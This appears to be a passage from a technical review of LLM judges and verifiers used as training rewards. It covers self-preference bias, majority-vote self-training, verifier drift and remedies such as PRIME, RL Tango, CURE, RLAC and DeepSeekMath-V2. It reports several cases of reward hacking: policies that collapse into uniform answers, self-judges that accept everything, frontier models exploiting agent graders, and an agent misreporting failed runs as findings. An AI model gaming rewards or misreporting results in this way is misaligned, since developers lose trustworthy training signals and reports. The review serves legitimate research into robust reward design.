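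Panickssery and colleagues then asked whether the models preferred their own summaries because they recognised them. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better or worse, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. They also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their name. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2, so the evidence that recognition causes the preference is mixed.

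A judge may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for this in medicine by comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did, even without knowing who had written it. Showing the judges the models' names reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

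Greater capability doesn't seem to remove the bias either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more biased.

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported self-preference in some of the strongest public models. Epoch had tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Unlike the summary experiment, this comparison had a standard of quality independent of the models, which showed that their preference was mistaken.

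In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra misread the results of its own pilot experiment on other models. It had set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If it assumed that the limit was high enough, the missing answers would have looked like a real result. A preference for its own style can't explain this mistake.

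### Telling style from missed errors

Rewriting the answers in a neutral style might help a judge that favours its own style, but a judge that misses its own errors needs information it doesn't have. The Epoch and medical results could reflect either problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* suggests shared style or a preference for certain kinds of evidence as the explanation, but a judge that makes the same medical error as the answer would also rank it too highly.

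Résumés provide better evidence about style because they have no correct answer for a judge to get wrong. *AI Self Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* finds that models consistently prefer their own résumés to those written by people or other models, even after controlling for content quality.

To study missed errors, researchers need questions with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when the other model's answer was the correct one, it still chose its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the figure was 73%.

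The two MATH500 figures are compatible because a strong solver's own answer is usually correct. Suppose it is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs. If the solver chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, about 96.5% of its choices in its own favour are correct. The average is therefore high even though the model usually chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong.

The 86% figure doesn't by itself show that the model favours its own answers, because the problems it got wrong are mostly ones it finds hard, and it might misjudge anyone's answers to them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference. If a judge chose its own wrong answers 86% of the time and the other model's 80% of the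 time, only 6 points would be self-preference, and the rest would come from the difficulty of the problems.

Rewording the answers is another way to separate the two explanations. A paraphrase keeps the reasoning and its errors, so it shouldn't help a judge that shares the misunderstanding. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) reports that judges became more accurate when the text was changed to obscure who had written it, although some kinds of change didn't help. At least some of the errors therefore came from the wording. But Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict, which suggests they had missed some errors because they checked too little. Both causes seem to be real, but these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

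### Majority votes as rewards

Chen, Wang and colleagues trained models to judge their own answers, using a program with reference answers to supply the correct verdicts. Without reference answers, a developer can have the policy answer each question many times and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one.

On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong, but every wrong answer that differs from it still gets the correct reward of 0. The table shows a made-up example with eight attempts at each of three questions.

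| Question | Attempts | Most common answer | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five correct, three different wrong answers | Correct | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | Two with the same wrong answer, six with other wrong answers, all different | Wrong | 6 of 8 |
| 3 | Two with the same wrong answer, one correct, five with other wrong answers, all different | Wrong | 5 of 8 |

Only one of the three majority answers is correct, but 19 of the 24 rewards (79%) are. Gupta and Joshi describe a real case from Zuo and colleagues in which 37% of majority answers and 92% of rewards were correct at the start of training. This gap depends on the wrong answers being scattered. On the fraction problem, where four of the eight attempts give 7, only the rewards for G and H would be correct.

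A high share of correct rewards can also be misleading, because most of the correct rewards are zeros given to scattered wrong answers. In the table, GRPO gives each of the matching wrong answers to questions 2 and 3 an advantage of +1.73. Each correct answer to question 1 gets only +0.77, and the correct answer to question 3 gets −0.58.

If training continues until all eight attempts at each question give the original majority answer, every attempt earns full reward, but only the eight rewards for question 1 are correct. The share of correct rewards falls from 79% to 33%. The policy's accuracy still rises, from 6 of 24 attempts to 8 of 24, because it now always solves the question it used to solve most of the time. It no longer solves the one question it used to solve occasionally.

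### Early gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based on a majority vote among 32 answers per question. They trained a separate policy on each of three sets of mathematics problems and tested the policies on other competition problems. At its best, each policy was about twice as accurate as the original model. For two of the training sets, the policy roughly matched the peak accuracy of one trained with correct answers.

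The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is more difficult. When trained on this set, the policy reached its peak accuracy after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final accuracy of the policy trained with correct answers. Its accuracy on the test problems then collapsed while its reward for agreeing with itself suddenly rose. By the end it wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the question. This earns full reward because the attempts all agree.

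The policy also collapsed on an easier training set after more than two passes through the data. But it didn't collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on just the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. It settled on one answer to each problem. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so learning stopped, as in the three-question example. The researchers suspect that a large supply of new questions pushes the policy towards giving the same answer to all of them.

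Later studies measured how far a policy's own reward can diverge from actual correctness. Gupta and Joshi report that in a majority-vote run by He and colleagues, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In a run by Ye and colleagues, the accuracy of the policy's answers during training fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward rose. He and colleagues also tested other rewards based on a model's own outputs, and all of them eventually led to collapse when the model trained on large collections of problems. Even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps.

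Average accuracy can hide damage before a collapse. In a study by Lin and colleagues, training caused three models, taken together, to lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gain it for only 0.7%, although single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen when a policy becomes more reliable on problems it already tends to solve, as with question 1, but loses those it solves only occasionally.

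One remedy is to stop the rewards from changing along with the policy. Shafayat and colleagues stored majority votes from the original model and trained on those answers. Training was much more stable, and the policy did about as well as with votes that were updated throughout. But freezing the source of the reward doesn't always help. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that rewarded a policy for the model's confidence in its answers. The policy began exploiting a frozen copy of the scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy lasted for all 150 steps. Similar rewards collapsed in longer runs elsewhere, however. Stored answers probably worked better than the frozen scorer because they stay the same whatever the policy writes, while a frozen scorer scores each new output and may overrate some of them.

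Training on easier problems also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO where the original model's answers agreed most, which they could identify without knowing the correct answers. The policy kept improving over three passes and became about as accurate as one trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. This is promising where a developer has enough easy problems, but it doesn't correct errors that most of the model's answers share.

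### Adding an outside check

A developer can use a small set of problems with known correct answers to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, as a labelled set and could stop training close to the policy's peak on every test set. Stopping then preserves the early gains but doesn't add to them, so on DAPO the policy would still perform worse than one trained with correct answers.

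Outside checks can also correct the rewards themselves. Gupta and Joshi describe three ways of doing this:

- **Formal proof:** JURY-RL takes the majority answer and tries to prove it in Lean. On average over nine benchmarks, one of its policies scored 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training with correct answers, and two other models gave similar results.
- **Some correct answers:** Labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.
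- **Weighted votes:** A verifier that uses outside tools gave extra weight to some answers in the vote. This beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, even though only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were correct.

The last result makes sense when correct answers are rare. If 5% of a policy's answers to a hard question are correct, a precision of 25% means an accepted answer is five times as likely to be correct as one picked at random. This signal is useful for adjusting a vote but too weak to decide it. When the researchers used the same verifier to discard answers outright, results got worse.

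These methods recover much of the loss, but most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where tools can check an answer or prove it. JURY-RL first has to translate each answer into a formal statement, which wouldn't be possible for a summary or a medical recommendation. The early gains from self-training may also depend on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, reconstructed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that many of the problems were in Qwen's training data. The same model also improved with random rewards, so some of its gains from majority voting may have little to do with the votes.

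For tasks without such tools, one alternative is a judge from another model family. Lu and colleagues found that models gained more from checking other families' answers than from checking their own, but they tested judges for selecting answers, and a judge that helps with selection can still fail as a training reward. Models from different families also make some of the same mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the nine judges together were worth only about two independent votes.

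## Keeping a verifier accurate while the policy changes

An unchanged verifier can become less accurate during training because the policy's mistakes change. Suppose a verifier rejects 90% of answers with obvious mistakes and 20% of answers with only subtle ones. At first, 80% of the policy's wrong answers contain an obvious mistake, so the verifier's true negative rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%. Training penalises obvious mistakes most often, so they disappear first. Once only 10% of wrong answers contain one, the verifier rejects just 27% of wrong answers. The policy may also start making kinds of mistakes that were absent from the verifier's training data.

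### The evidence for drift

Gupta and Joshi illustrate this drift with a verifier whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger. The rates come from Zhou and colleagues, who had Qwen2.5-72B judge answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The two generators are finished models from different companies, and the experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that training a single policy has an effect this large. Gupta and Joshi acknowledge this, and treat drift as a hypothesis for checkers that have a reference answer.

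The evidence is more direct for verifiers without one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a policy to write programs while a frozen critic wrote tests meant to expose errors in them. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained an image generator on scores from a frozen judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on a weak judge's scores for medical answers.

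| Frozen verifier | Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic that writes tests | Share of its tests that exposed a real error | 42.3% | 33.9% |
| Image judge | Rank correlation with outside scorers | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Weak medical judge | Share of newly credited criteria that were wrong | 39% | 65% |

The critic's result is the hardest to interpret, because a better policy makes fewer errors for it to expose. However, a critic that kept training stayed above 39% against a policy that improved more, so the frozen critic probably fell behind. The image judge gave higher scores while the generator lost 7.6 points on GenEval, a separate test of whether images match their prompts. Drift isn't inevitable, because with a strong medical judge the share of credits awarded wrongly did not grow.

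### Relabelling the policy's new outputs

One remedy is to label the policy's latest outputs and keep training the verifier on them. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, do this with a method called PRIME. The policy and the verifier start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the verifier is an implicit reward model that scores every token. Each training step works as follows:

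1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions.
2. A program grades them against reference answers or software tests, and a filter removes questions that are too easy or too hard.
3. The verifier scores each token of the remaining answers.
4. The verifier trains on these answers, using the grades as labels.
5. The policy trains on a combination of the token scores and the grades.

The labels require no extra work because the policy's training needs the grades anyway. The main extra computation is running and updating a second model as large as the policy. After 240 steps, the policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when it trained on the grades alone.

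Cui and colleagues also tried a verifier they had already trained on 500,000 answers from Llama and Qwen models. When they froze it, its accuracy started high and then fell as the policy trained, while the accuracy of verifiers that kept learning rose. A verifier trained only on the policy's own answers produced a better policy than the one with the extra training, even when the latter also kept learning. Cui and colleagues suspect that the extra data hurt because it came from other models.

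More accurate scores did not always help the policy. Updating the verifier before it scored each batch, rather than after, made it more accurate but barely changed the policy's reward.

PRIME works only where a trusted checker already exists, and the verifier inherits any errors in the checker's grades.

### Training the policy and verifier together

PRIME's verifier learns to predict grades. *RL Tango* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier that writes out its reasoning. It updates the verifier once for every three policy updates. The verifier marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect and gives a final verdict. It gets a reward when that verdict agrees with the answer key, plus a smaller one for following the required format. Its training uses no labels for individual steps. The policy's reward depends on both whether its answer matches the key and how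 the verifier marks its steps.

Most of the policy's early solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. Weighting each example by one over the square root of the number of examples in its class fixed this. With nine wrong solutions for every correct one, each correct solution counts three times as much as a wrong one.

After 200 policy updates, the policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO without the verifier. It matched GRPO's final accuracy after 60 updates. The reduction in compute is smaller than the reduction in updates, because the verifier writes a check of every solution and needs its own training.

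In a smaller experiment, 1.5-billion-parameter models learned to join the last letters of a list of words. The policy ended up worse with a frozen verifier than with no verifier. But the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, and its accuracy changed only slightly as the policy improved, so the result shows the harm of inaccurate feedback more than the harm of drift.

To limit reward hacking, *RL Tango* also reduces the weight on the verifier's marks during training, from 10% to 0.1% with GRPO. By the end, the policy learns almost entirely from the answer key. The experiments don't show whether a jointly trained verifier could safely provide most of the reward throughout training.

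For programming, *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests. The model writes a batch of each for every task, and the rewards depend on which programs pass which tests, including some trusted tests. Training doesn't require correct programs as examples. CURE improved the coding accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 5.3% and their best-of-N accuracy by 9.0%. Running every program on every test can take a lot of compute, since 16 programs and 16 tests require 256 runs per task.

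### Giving the verifier an opposing goal

In RLAC (Wu et al.), a critic looks for one likely error in the policy's output, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An outside validator then checks only that point. If the error is real, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. Otherwise, the policy receives 1 and the critic receives 0. Training both models on these rewards encourages the critic to look for new mistakes as the policy stops making old ones.

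RLAC can require far less checking than training that checks every claim. On eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9% with about 77,000 validator calls. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% with about 439,000 calls.

Freezing the critic had a less obvious effect. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the policy trained with a frozen critic had slightly higher factual precision than the one whose critic kept learning (82.5% against 81.7%). But it made fewer correct claims per biography (17.8 against 21.6), so it had partly avoided criticism by saying less. In programming, the two policies scored 92.1% and 93.3% respectively on HumanEval, a difference of about two problems.

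### What stops the two models from sharing a mistake

A policy and verifier trained together can still agree on something false. In the discount example, the wrong program passed the model's own tests. Rewarding that agreement would reinforce the shared misreading, whereas a trusted test for a $100 order would expose it.

PRIME, *RL Tango*, CURE and RLAC all use outside information of this kind. In RLAC, opposing goals were not enough without reliable verdicts. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the policy's factual precision fell to 60.7%, below the 61.9% it had before training.

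Outside labels prevent only the mistakes they cover, and the answer key in *RL Tango* covers only final answers. If the policy writes a solution like attempt B on the fraction problem, it earns the answer-key reward, and the verifier earns its own reward for accepting the solution.

A verifier that trains only on recent outputs may also stop catching older mistakes, which the policy could then make again. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) addresses this with a method that learns from expert demonstrations. In each round, the method retrains the reward model to distinguish the demonstrations from the outputs of every policy so far.

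### When the policy supplies all the labels

When a verifier is trained without outside labels, the easiest way to raise the reward may be to make the verifier more lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained one model to follow instructions and to judge its own responses against a checklist. Within 400 steps, its accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself rose. It had started to answer "yes" to almost every checklist item. To counter this, they train the verifier on new and replayed labelled examples and penalise it for accepting everything.

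Chen and Pan found a related problem when their image generator and judge shared weights. The judge received no direct training, but updates to the generator changed it. On a fixed set of good and bad images, the judge's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.63. Freezing the judge prevented this change but also kept it from adapting as the generator changed.

They then tried updating the frozen judge between rounds of training, using its own verdicts on the generator's latest images as labels. Each update helped briefly, but the best agreement with the outside scorers fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Training a judge on its own verdicts gives it no information about which ones are wrong, and majority-vote rewards have the same problem.

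A small amount of outside scoring worked much better. Chen and Pan updated the judge to follow the generator for 250 steps, froze the judge, and then sent about one image in 16 to outside scorers, choosing the images whose scores had drifted most. On two benchmarks and two generators, this gave better results than sending every image to the outside scorers. The outside scorers are themselves models trained on human preferences, so their scores are an independent check but can still be wrong.

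### Checking the verifier's criticisms

Proofs have no final answer for a program to check, so experts have to provide the first labels. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict its score.

The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate its criticisms and trained a second verifier to do the same. Multiplying the first verifier's reward by the second's rating raised the average quality of the first's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, without making its scores less accurate. But the second verifier also produced these quality figures, so part of the gain could come from the first learning to write the kind of criticism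 that the second rates highly.

The policy writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × agreement with the verifier's score × quality of the self-assessment

where agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two scores. The table gives the highest possible reward in several cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
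| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw in a proof is better than hiding it, and fixing it is better still. But the reward measures agreement with the verifier, so if the verifier misses a flaw, a policy that admits it earns less than one that claims the proof is perfect.

As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to label. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by generating many independent criticisms of each proof and having the second verifier check them. If enough of the harshest criticisms held up, the proof got the score those criticisms had given it. If no criticism held up, it got a 1, and unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. If each criticism has a 20% chance of finding a real flaw, sixteen independent criticisms have a 97% chance of finding it. But generating more criticisms won't help if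 the verifier can't recognise the flaw at all.

This process replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Mathematicians confirmed that the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That took a large search, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 criticisms of each. The result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the second verifier or the reward for self-assessment contributed.

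### Combining rules with a model

A hybrid verifier uses a language model to recheck answers that its rules reject. As a policy's answers become more varied, this can recover some of the correct answers that the rules miss. TinyV, a hybrid verifier that Gupta and Joshi describe, uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It improved the policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The hybrid that Huang and colleagues tested produced a 2.3-point gain but increased training time by 25.7%.

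Accepting more correct answers can also mean accepting more wrong ones. Suppose the rules accept 86% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the model then checks the answers they reject, accepting 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The true positive rate rises to 97.2%, but the false positive rate rises from zero to 10%. J, the difference between the two rates, rises only from 0.86 to 0.872. The policy may also learn to produce the wrong answers that the model accepts, as happened with the fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues tested.

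### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If a developer knows the verifier's true positive rate, T, and false positive rate, F, they can correct for random errors by replacing each verdict (1 or 0) with

corrected reward = (verdict − F) / (T − F)

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (T = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (F = 0.3), the corrected reward is 1.17 for an accepted answer and −0.5 for a rejected one. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The correction only subtracts a constant and rescales the reward. GRPO's normalisation would undo both steps, so the correction has to come after it. The correction also magnifies random variation when T and F are close.

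Drift can make the correction wrong. If F rises to 0.6 but the developer keeps using 0.3, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.5 instead of 0. A method by Cai and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, avoids part of this problem by continually estimating the false negative rate. To do this, it sends about 10% of the answers that the rules reject to a small language model. When false negatives depended on an answer's format, the policy scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With ordinary rule-based rewards, the correction added only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

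The correction failed when wrong reference answers matched the policy's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. An average error rate can't show which answers the verifier gets wrong.

### Auditing during training

A developer can detect drift by labelling a sample of the policy's latest outputs and recalculating the verifier's error rates. With 100 wrong answers and a false positive rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a rise to 30% would be easy to see. But if the policy is right 90% of the time, the developer must label about 1,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones. A random sample of 100 outputs also has a 37% chance of missing an exploit that appears in 1% of outputs, so it makes sense to check unusually high-scoring outputs too.

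Audits can guide repairs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, checking 16 programs per task helped predict which test suites would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the expected false positives. In another, researchers searched for text that made a judge accept bad answers, then trained the judge to reject it. This prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused in earlier runs. A new search still found text that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so one round of repair isn't enough.

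Trusted labels can also enter training directly, but Egashira and colleagues needed a correct checker on every second step to prevent collapse.

### Tests during training and on fixed data

PRIME, *RL Tango*, CURE, RLAC and *DeepSeekMath-V2* trained policies with their verifiers, and researchers have also tested hybrid verifiers and reward correction in reinforcement learning. These results don't establish that every method still works when a policy learns to exploit its weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. None of the reward corrections had been tested against such an error.

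Researchers have tested other remedies only on fixed data. Training a judge on cut-off responses labelled as wrong reduced its acceptance of certain empty phrases to 0.1%, but the researchers did not use that judge to train a policy. Methods that combine several judges while allowing for their shared errors have not been tested in training a policy either. Protections for the programs that grade agents have been tested mostly on models that had already finished training.

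### Long agent tasks

Updating a verifier is harder when an attempt involves many actions, because each new label may require running the whole task again. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) describes the usual setup for long tasks, in which a fixed program, rather than a learned reward model, scores the finished attempt 1 or 0. This avoids retraining a verifier, but the program can still have flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 frontier models, when tested, exploited such graders at rates ranging from 0% to 22.3%.

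It is also hard to tell from one final score which action caused a failure. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) therefore adapts implicit rewards to score each action, using the policy's previous version as the reference model, so the reference changes along with the policy. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, November 2026) proposes separate step verifiers for different domains and adds their scores to the reward for the final outcome. The same verifiers can work with different agents, which saves effort but may expose them to mistakes they weren't built to catch.

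Gupta and Joshi found audits of agent verifiers but no studies of how the verifiers' errors affect training. Some related evidence comes from Mohsin and colleagues' coding agent, which learned to write patches and tests together. As it learned, its tests also became a better way to choose among its own patches, so in that case the verifier improved along with the policy.
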